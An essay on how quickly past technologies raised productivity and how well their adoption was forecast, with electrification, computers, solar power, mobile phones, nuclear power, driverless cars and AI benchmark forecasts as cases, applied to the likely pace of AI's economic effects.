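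David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Devine (1983) found a similar change in labour productivity over a longer period, with manufacturing output per hour growing by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% after.

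Factory owners had a good reason to delay switching from steam to electricity. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $100,000 a year to run. An electric one would cost $110,000 a year, with $80,000 for running it and $30,000 for the new building and machines. The owner saves $10,000 a year by keeping the old factory. Once it wears out, electricity becomes the cheaper choice, because a new steam-powered factory would cost $130,000 a year, including construction. A better technology can therefore spread slowly even when every owner makes the right decision.

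Electricity was only one cause of the productivity surge of the 1920s. Regional power companies had made electricity much cheaper, and firms were investing heavily in new plants. Mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and hourly wages, adjusted for prices, were 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to save labour and to keep experienced workers. David and Wright think the surge came from these changes happening together. If they are right, the 40-year delay is a poor guide to how long another technology will take.

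### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, compared this puzzle with the slow start of electrification. He later estimated that computers had spread through American business by the late 1980s about as far as electric power had spread through American factories by around 1900.

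Computers were also still a small part of the economy. David cites Daniel Sichel's calculation that from 1987 to 1993, computer hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and its stock grew by 17% a year. Software earned 0.7% and its stock grew by 15% a year. Together they added only about 0.26 percentage points a year to economic growth.

The way firms used personal computers limited the benefit further. David argues that the computers improved the look of reports and presentations but did little to change how groups of people worked together. Firms used many office computers mostly as simple terminals for an older mainframe. New software kept adding features that took people time to learn.

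Productivity growth in American business rose from 1.5% a year in 1991–1995 to 2.4% in 1996–2001. The contribution of computers and communications equipment rose by 0.92 percentage points, enough to account for the whole increase. About 0.36 points of that came from productivity gains in the industry that made the equipment, and the other 0.56 came from the additional equipment that firms bought. The second figure is less certain because growth accounting assumes, without testing, that equipment earns a normal return.

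Crafts concludes that computers benefited the economy quickly by historical standards, and that the real puzzle may be why people expected so much so soon. Crafts's earlier comparison, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), also found that their contribution was already relatively large before 1995.

Estimates of how long computers took to raise productivity depend on the starting date. The productivity surge of the late 1990s came about 25 years after the first microprocessor but about 45 years after the first commercial computers. Any forecast for AI has the same problem. A 40-year delay like electricity's would end in 2062 if counted from the release of ChatGPT, but in the 1990s if counted from the first neural networks of the 1950s.

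### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm can lower its measured productivity at first and raise it later. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of its graph.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who produce $10 million of goods a year. It reorganises around AI, and for two years ten of the workers do nothing but clean up records, write new procedures and train their colleagues. In the fourth year everyone is back at their normal work, and the new methods raise output by 5%.

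| Year | Goods produced | Value of reorganisation work | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | None | $100,000 |
| 2 | $9 million | $1 million | $90,000 |
| 3 | $9 million | $1 million | $90,000 |
| 4 | $10.5 million | None | $105,000 |

Statisticians count the ten workers' wages and hours but do not count the new procedures as output, because nobody buys them. Measured productivity falls by 10% in the second year, although the firm is producing as much value as before. In the fourth year it rises by almost 17%, although the true improvement since the first year is only 5%.

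In the third year the firm spends as much on reorganising as in the second, and measured productivity stays the same. The uncounted investment therefore makes growth look too low only while such spending is rising. If many firms have recently begun to reorganise around AI, national figures could be understating productivity growth now and would overstate it later.

The J-curve cannot show that the later gains will come. A firm that wastes two years on a useless AI project can have the same productivity figures for those years as one that invests wisely. David warned that firms also spend money during such transitions on methods they eventually abandon.

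### The case for decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, as earlier technologies did. In AI as Normal Technology, they write that inventing steam power was not enough for an industrial revolution, since the Roman Empire had the invention but no such revolution. They say that after a model becomes capable, companies still have to build useful products, workers have to learn to use them, organisations have to change, and governments have to settle the rules. How long these steps take depends on people and institutions, however fast the models improve.

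They also think developers have to do much of this work separately for each field, even if the underlying model is general. Mistakes by an agent that treats patients can do far more harm than mistakes by one that compares products for a shopper. Some limits are deliberate. For example, an AI that knew more than a medical researcher still could not fully replace one, because society will not let AI run large medical experiments on people as it sees fit.

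The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* adds examples of technology that existed for decades without much use. London still employs well-paid Underground drivers, although part or all of their job could have been automated long ago. Better AI does not remove this kind of obstacle to adoption, although the essay's claims about what AI cannot do are out of date.

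Computers and communications equipment added 1.79 percentage points to productivity growth in the late 1990s. The internet was only part of that, but it was one reason firms bought the equipment, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the internet barely affected GDP is too strong.

### Why AI could spread faster

AI is far easier to start using than electricity was, because people can use it on the phones and computers they already have, without wiring a building or buying a machine. A company can also release an improved model to all its customers on the same day, whereas a mill owner had to buy a new steam engine to get a better one. Equipment should therefore delay AI less than it delayed electricity, but factories took years to improve their layouts even after they had electric power.

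AI can also help with its own installation. It can write the software that connects it to a firm's old databases, convert the records and answer employees' questions about the new system. Electric motors could not help redesign the factories that used them. Most of the remaining work is settling questions of authority, such as who is responsible when AI approves a bad loan, which a more capable model does not resolve.

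The most important difference is that AI may be able to take over a whole task without any rebuilding. A firm that sends contracts to an outside translator can send them to an AI model instead without changing anything else. Freelance work suits this because the client already writes a brief and checks the result. The rise in the share of freelance projects automated, to 41% in November 2026, could therefore affect that market quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical that AI agents can replace employees in the same way. Employees rely on knowledge that nobody has written down.

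New companies offer another way to avoid slow reorganisation. They have no old factories to write off or routines to change, so they can design the work around AI from the start. But they need time to win customers from established firms, especially in banking or medicine, where they also need licences.

AI's contribution to economic growth could also become noticeable more suddenly than steam's did. Steam power per worker grew by only about 4–5% a year. If payments for AI made up 0.1% of national income and its use tripled every year at constant prices, Crafts's formula would give a contribution of about 0.1 percentage points in the first year, 0.3 in the second and 1 in the third (using logarithms, since tripling is a large change). This assumes that AI is worth what firms pay for it, and spending cannot triple for long, but a contribution too small to notice could become large within a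 few years.

### How far AI has spread

People have taken up AI very quickly. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023, a year after its launch, and more than 800 million in October 2025, so the number doubled about every eight months. The 2025 figure was roughly a tenth of the world's population, so it could double only about three more times before it included everyone.

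Firms have moved more slowly. The US Census Bureau began asking businesses about their recent use of AI in September 2023, and the share reporting use rose from about 4% to about 10% over the next two years. The question covered only the production of goods or services until November 2025, when the Bureau widened it to include any business function and the share jumped to about 17%. A bakery that used AI only to write advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Most of the jump therefore came from the change in wording, and a graph that joined the two series would exaggerate the growth in AI use.

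Even the comparison between people and firms is rough, because a corner shop and a large bank each count as one firm in the Census figure. If large firms adopt AI first, the share of workers whose employer uses it is higher than the share of firms that use it.

Neither series distinguishes trying a tool from reorganising work around it. An insurance company counts as a user whether its staff use a chatbot to polish letters or it lets AI settle simple claims and sends only disputed ones to staff. Polishing letters with a chatbot is like attaching an electric motor to a factory's old shafts, whereas having AI settle claims requires the company to change its records, its checks and many people's jobs. ChatGPT's user numbers show that AI has avoided the delays in getting equipment to people, but they are little guide to progress in the slower second stage, when work is reorganised. Most of electricity's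 gains came in that stage.

### Two per cent a year

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, as electricity, engines, computers and the internet spread. Even that steady rate can bring enormous change, since it multiplies income by 16 over 140 years.

The slow spread of technology helps explain why growth has been so steady. An invention that eventually raises output by half adds only about 0.8% a year if it takes 50 years to spread. The economy gains from several such inventions at once, and new ones begin to raise output as the gains from old ones run out. Productivity growth has still varied widely between periods. By David's figures, total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966, then hardly at all until 1989. Income kept growing after 1966 partly because more people took jobs and firms invested in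 more equipment.

Jones suggests that growth might have slowed without these great inventions. If so, AI could be the latest of them and keep growth at 2% for a few more decades. This explanation fits the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, because researchers then need new tools just to maintain the old pace.

Growth may instead have stayed at 2% because people still had to do most of the research. If so, AI that could automate much cognitive work, including the search for new ideas, would differ from electricity, and the old trend would be a poor guide. The Gradient counters that trend growth in income per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, so expecting much more would require strong evidence. But it acknowledges that growth was once close to zero, so at least one large acceleration has already happened.

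Jones thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, even if the change takes 30 years instead of five. Whether that would raise the growth rate depends on the rest of the economy. In the late 1990s, computers and communications equipment added 1.79 points a year to productivity growth, more than four times steam's largest contribution. But total productivity growth was only 2.4% a year, because everything else added about 0.6 points.

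## Forecasts of new technologies that proved too low or too high

People who expect AI to change the economy quickly often point out that experts badly underestimated solar power and mobile phones. Sceptics cite nuclear power and driverless cars, which fell short of forecasts. A forecast can be wrong about how good or cheap a technology becomes, how widely people adopt it, or how much it changes the economy. The same technology can exceed one of these forecasts and fall short of another.

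The table compares what happened with well-known forecasts.

| Technology | Performance or cost | Adoption | Effect on the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Cheaper than forecast | Far above forecasts for two decades, below them in 2026 | About 9% of electricity so far |
| DNA sequencing | Cheaper than the trend in computing suggested | Routine in research | Slower to change medicine than promised |
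| Mobile phones | Cheaper than forecast | Far above forecast | Larger than such low forecasts implied |
| Nuclear electricity | More expensive than forecast | Far below forecast | Far below forecast |
| Supersonic airliners | As fast as planned, but too expensive to run | Far below forecast | Almost none |
| Driverless cars | Reliable years later than forecast | Far below forecast | Small so far |
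| AI in radiology | Good at some images, not at the whole job | Common as an aid | No fall in demand for radiologists |

### Solar power

In 2000 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, expected the world to have 18 gigawatts (GW) of solar power by 2020, according to Energy Bulletin. The actual total was over 700 GW, about 40 times as much.

The agency's later outlooks repeated the mistake. Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, observes that each outlook took the latest, higher figure for annual installations and assumed that installations would stay at about that level. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that the main scenario of the 2018 outlook had installations falling to 90 GW a year by 2035. By the IEA's count, the world installed 634 GW in 2025, about seven times the level projected for 2035.

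In the IEA's defence, its long-term outlooks are scenarios that assume governments will do only what they have already announced. But its shorter-term forecasts also needed large corrections. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) found that the IEA had raised its forecast of wind and solar growth for 2021 by nearly 40% in a year.

pv magazine describes a study of every outlook the agency published from 1993 to 2022. The study found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its projections of solar power, a small and fast-growing part of the total, were far too low.

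Recent forecasts of solar power have been too high. According to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026), annual installations grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* that the IEA now expects 547 GW of new installations in 2026, 14% less than in 2025, which would be the first fall in over a decade. The main cause is a Chinese reform that makes solar producers sell their power on the open market, at much lower prices than before. Some other large markets are also nearing saturation, and solar plants there have to switch off for more hours to avoid overloading the grid.

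In early 2025, the research company BloombergNEF forecast that 753 GW of solar capacity would be installed in 2026. pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026) reports that the forecast fell to 649 GW in December 2025 and 584 GW in October 2026, and Øvrebø gives 556 GW in November. If the latest figure is right, the first was 35% too high.

Both organisations expect growth to resume in 2027, but the IEA expects installations of only 632 GW in 2030, about the same as in 2025. The IEA's old assumption that installations would stay flat was wrong for two decades. It may now be roughly right, though at a far higher level than the IEA once forecast. Astral Codex Ten cites solar power as a trend that outlasted such predictions, but annual installations may now be levelling off.

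Despite this growth in installations, solar power met only about 9% of the world's demand for electricity in 2025.

### DNA sequencing

The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated that sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $1,200 in late 2015. A 2001 forecast that the cost would halve every two years, in line with Moore's law for computer chips, would have put it at about $740,000 in 2015, which is about 600 times too high.

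Most of the difference arose in the few years after 2007, when laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. After that, the cost fell much more slowly, to about $500 in 2022. The fall did not surprise everyone. In 2004 the institute started a programme to cut the cost to $1,000 in ten years, and the industry reached that price roughly on time.

Forecasts of the medical benefits of genome sequencing were too high. When scientists announced the first draft of the human genome in 2000, President Clinton said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, diseases. Ten years later Francis Collins, who had led the public project, wrote in Nature that it had not yet directly affected most people's health care. Sequencing has since become important in cancer treatment and for rare diseases, but a 100,000-fold fall in cost has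 not brought a comparable improvement in health. Doctors can do little with a sequence unless researchers know what its variations do and a treatment exists.

### Mobile phones

In the most repeated story about a forecast that was too low, the consultancy McKinsey told the American telephone company AT&T in the early 1980s that there would be only 900,000 mobile phone users by 2000. The United States alone had 109 million by then. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* applies the forecast to the United States, while So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (2024) applies it to the whole world.

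Older accounts don't mention McKinsey. The marketing professors Sheth and Sisodia credited the number to AT&T's Bell Labs in an article from about 1994. The economist Jerry Hausman (1997) mentions an AT&T prediction of about a million subscribers for 1999, but gives no source. WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History* comes closest to the origin, reporting that in 1981 the entrepreneur Craig McCaw found the figure of 900,000 in documents that AT&T had filed with the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). None of these accounts identifies the filing, so readers cannot use them to trace the forecast to its source. AT&T probably did make the forecast, but the evidence that McKinsey was involved is weak.

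Even this low forecast attracted an investor. McCaw used AT&T's data to persuade banks to lend him money for mobile licences, which then cost about $4.50 per inhabitant of the area they covered. In 1989 his company bought a competitor for $350 per inhabitant.

A better-documented forecast is Motorola's, which TIME's *In 1980 Motorola had no idea where the phone market would be* reproduces from a trade magazine of November 1980. Motorola predicted 207,399 phones in ten American markets in 2000, though it is unclear whether this meant sales or users. If those markets had a quarter of the country's users, the actual number of users was about 130 times the forecast.

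Forecasters got adoption of mobile phones wrong mostly because they misjudged the cost. According to Sheth and Sisodia, a handheld phone cost about $4,000 in the mid-1980s, and ten years later the cheapest cost less than $100. Forecasts improved once people could imagine an affordable phone. In a 1991 survey, AT&T found that more than half of American households would be interested in a pocket phone service if it had already been widely available for ten years.

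A forecast of mobile phone use made a decade earlier could have been too high. Hausman writes that the technology was ready in the early 1970s, but U.S. service did not begin until 1983, mainly because the FCC could not decide who should be allowed to offer it. He estimates that this indecision delayed service by seven to ten years, and that by the mid-1990s mobile phones were worth about $50 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid. This was less than 1% of national output, but far more than a market of 900,000 users could have produced.

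### Nuclear power and supersonic travel

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In 1974 the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have more than 4,000 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, but it had about 350 GW.

Part of the error came from assuming that exponential growth would continue. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades, and at that rate it would have increased almost sixfold between 1974 and 2000. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth slowed to between 2% and 3% a year, so electricity use only roughly doubled over that period. Utilities no longer needed most of the plants they had ordered, and cancelled many even before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

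Reactors also became more expensive to build, partly because regulators kept tightening safety rules during construction and high interest rates made each delay costly. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned much of the public against nuclear power. Nuclear plants now have a capacity of around 400 GW and supply about 9% of the world's electricity, roughly as much as solar power. Data centres have revived demand for nuclear power, and there is a plan to restart an undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island to supply Microsoft.

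Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed, met its performance target. It flew at twice the speed of sound and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 aircraft, but only 14 entered service, all with British Airways and Air France.

Concorde used far more fuel per passenger than an ordinary jet, and oil prices roughly quadrupled just before it entered service in 1976. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise, which removed many of the best routes. Concorde retired in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has carried passengers since. The American company Boom flew a small supersonic test aircraft in January 2025, and that June President Trump ordered regulators to lift the overland ban.

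### Driverless cars and radiologists

In 2012 Sergey Brin of Google said that ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. These forecasts did not seem absurd, because cars could already handle ordinary traffic, but a car without a human driver must also handle rare situations.

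It also takes a long time to show that a car can do this. If a car causes r deaths per mile on average, the chance that it drives n miles without causing one is

e^(−rn)

Traffic kills about 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, 275 million miles of driving would cause three deaths on average, and the chance of no deaths would be about 5% (e^(−3)). Kalra and Paddock therefore concluded in the RAND study *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

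Accidents also set the industry back. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, a year after one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has been more successful. Its paid driverless rides rose from about 250,000 a week in April 2025 to about 450,000 in December, a doubling time of nine or ten months. Americans make about a billion trips a day, so Waymo still accounted for only about one in 16,000. Brin's date was too early, but he may still prove right about the technology.

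In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and in 2025 American programmes offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology.

Hinton was partly right about performance. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women, AI support cut radiologists' readings by 44% and increased the number of cancers found. But most radiology AI products look for one or a few conditions in one kind of image, and they often do worse on images from another hospital. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scans to do and take responsibility for the result. Doctors have also been ordering more scans. Hinton told The New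 York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

### What studies of many technologies found

Famous forecasts are a poor sample because people remember the most embarrassing ones. Researchers can avoid this bias by collecting cost records for many technologies and applying the same forecasting rule to all of them.

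The two main rules are generalised versions of Moore's law and Wright's law. In the first, cost falls by a constant percentage every year. The second is named after Theodore Wright, an engineer who studied the cost of building aircraft in the 1930s. In his law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = a × x^(−w)

Here x is the total amount produced so far, and a and w are constants. For solar modules, each doubling has cut the cost by about 20%, which means that w is about 0.32. SolarPower Europe, an industry association that RenewEconomy cites, expects total solar capacity to grow from about 3 terawatts to 6.6 terawatts by 2030. That is 1.14 doublings, so if capacity is a fair measure of production, Wright's law predicts a cost of

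0.8^1.14 ≈ 0.78

times today's, a fall of 22% in about five years, or 5% a year. Capacity tripled over the previous four years, for which the same calculation gives a fall of more than 8% a year. Wright's law therefore predicts that costs will fall more slowly when growth slows, while Moore's law predicts no change.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested such rules on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). For each past year, they made forecasts using only the data available by then and compared them with what happened. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their main result, that Wright's law forecast best and Moore's law was "not far behind". *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one rule's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount. One would expect this if production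 usually grows at a steady rate, because costs that fall with each doubling of production then also fall steadily over time.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it moves by an average amount each year plus a random shock. In the simplest version, a forecast τ years ahead from m years of data has a typical error, in logarithms, of

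K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of the yearly shocks. The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second arises because the forecaster has to estimate the average yearly change from a limited record, and an error in that estimate grows with every year of the forecast.

If K is 0.1, a ten-year forecast based on 20 years of data will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.5. With only five years of data, the factor is about 1.7, and two-thirds of the variance in the error comes from not knowing the true rate. When Farmer and Lafond tested a version of this model on 53 technologies, the spread of the errors was about what it predicted. A cost trend can therefore support a forecast with a realistic range of error, but the range for a decade ahead is very wide if the trend has lasted only two or three years, as the faster growth in AI time horizons has.

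These results may not apply directly to AI. The costs of all 53 technologies had clearly been falling, so the study measures how well forecasters can extend an established trend, not how often a new technology develops one. AI's costs are also falling far faster than usual. Solar modules got about 10% cheaper each year, while Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given AI capability falls five- to tenfold a year.

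Way, Ives and colleagues applied these methods to energy in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022). They also collected 2,905 projections from large energy models of how quickly the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year, and none exceeded 6%. The actual decline was 15% a year. This comparison is much stronger evidence of bias than a few notorious forecasts, because it includes every projection they found. But models that share assumptions tend to make the same mistake, so the 2,905 projections are much weaker evidence than 2,905 independent ones would be.

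They found no such decline for nuclear power or for fossil fuels, whose inflation-adjusted prices are about what they were a century ago. So a long enough record of a technology's costs can help show whether it is likely to keep getting cheaper, as solar power has.

*Discontinuous Progress in History* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examined 38 trends for sudden jumps, which no cost curve would predict. It found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate all at once. One was the arrival of nuclear weapons, which greatly increased explosive energy per kilogram. The group had looked for trends where it suspected a jump, so jumps are less common in technology as a whole, and a forecaster needs a specific reason to expect one.

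### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score as of June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Their central forecast was 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) made predictions about AI. Three years later it compared their predictions with the results. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the outcomes that occurred by mid-2025.

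| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better, but both groups thought such rapid progress was unlikely. A single error about how quickly language models would improve could produce all four failures, so they are not independent. They also do not show that the groups were equally wrong about how AI would affect society.

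*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, at least in its first year. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025 and graded its predictions for that year in February 2026. It found that quantitative measures had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the other predictions were on schedule. For example, the scenario predicted that AI would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by the middle of 2025, when the best published score was about 75%. At 65% of the predicted pace, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months. The project was grading its own predictions, but the error it reported made its scenario look less accurate.

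On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system has moved in both directions. In 2020 it was about 50 years away. By the end of 2024 it had moved up to 2031, but during 2025 it slipped to about 2033, even though AI was improving quickly by most measures. The question's conditions are unusually broad. A single system must pass a long Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car from its parts. Forecasters who become more optimistic about programming but less optimistic about robots could push the date back. Nobody can grade the forecasts until such a system appears, so a change in the median shows only that opinion has changed.

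Even forecasters who know the data well can overcorrect. On 14 January 2026, a METR staff member predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be over 40. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and the forecaster added a little in case the faster recent growth continued.

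After Claude Opus 4.6's result in February, the same forecaster raised the estimate to over 100 hours. One reason was that the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. Another was that large projects are easier to divide than small ones. A team can split a month's work into separate pieces, while a one-hour repair usually needs one person throughout. Agents that can manage tasks of about 80 hours might therefore be able to work on projects of almost any size, though the forecaster doubted that this would fully work.

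GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week, or around 40 hours, which is near the top of the January range and well below the revised estimate. Another doubling by the end of December would bring it to 80 hours. The comparison is rough because METR measured Astra on a different set of tasks, but the January forecast seems to have been too low, and the revised one may prove too high.

### How much to infer from an underestimate

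Experts underestimated solar power, but that alone is almost no evidence about AI. Even if half of all technology forecasts were too low and half too high, a writer could fill a book with examples of either kind. To learn from past errors, a forecaster has to know how often they occur among comparable forecasts, including little-known ones.

A consistent error by the same forecaster, using the same method for the same quantity, is more useful for correcting later forecasts. For most of the past two decades, raising the IEA's solar forecasts would have made them more accurate. But such a correction can fail without warning when conditions change. In early 2025, raising BloombergNEF's forecast for 2026 by 40%, the size of the IEA's revision in 2021, would have given about 1,050 GW, nearly twice what BloombergNEF now expects.

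When forecasters give a probability of 7% to something that then happens, they may have set their central estimate too low or their range too narrow. If the range was too narrow, they should give more weight to slow progress as well as to fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's results suggest that its panels' central estimates for AI benchmarks were too low, because the errors all went the same way. It would be reasonable to expect somewhat faster progress on benchmarks over the next year or two than similar panels predict, unless they have already corrected for their past errors.

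That correction should not extend to forecasts of AI's economic effects. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than the cost of computing, but sequencing did not transform medicine as soon as forecast. Concorde reached its planned speed but did not find a market. In METR's first trial with programmers, experts expected AI to save a lot of time, but it slowed the work down. One small trial does not establish that experts overestimate AI's usefulness, but it is a reason not to assume that people who underestimated AI's test scores have also underestimated its effect on work. Forecasts of AI's effect on national output mostly cover the next ten years and are only a few years old, so it is too early to calculate a correction from them.
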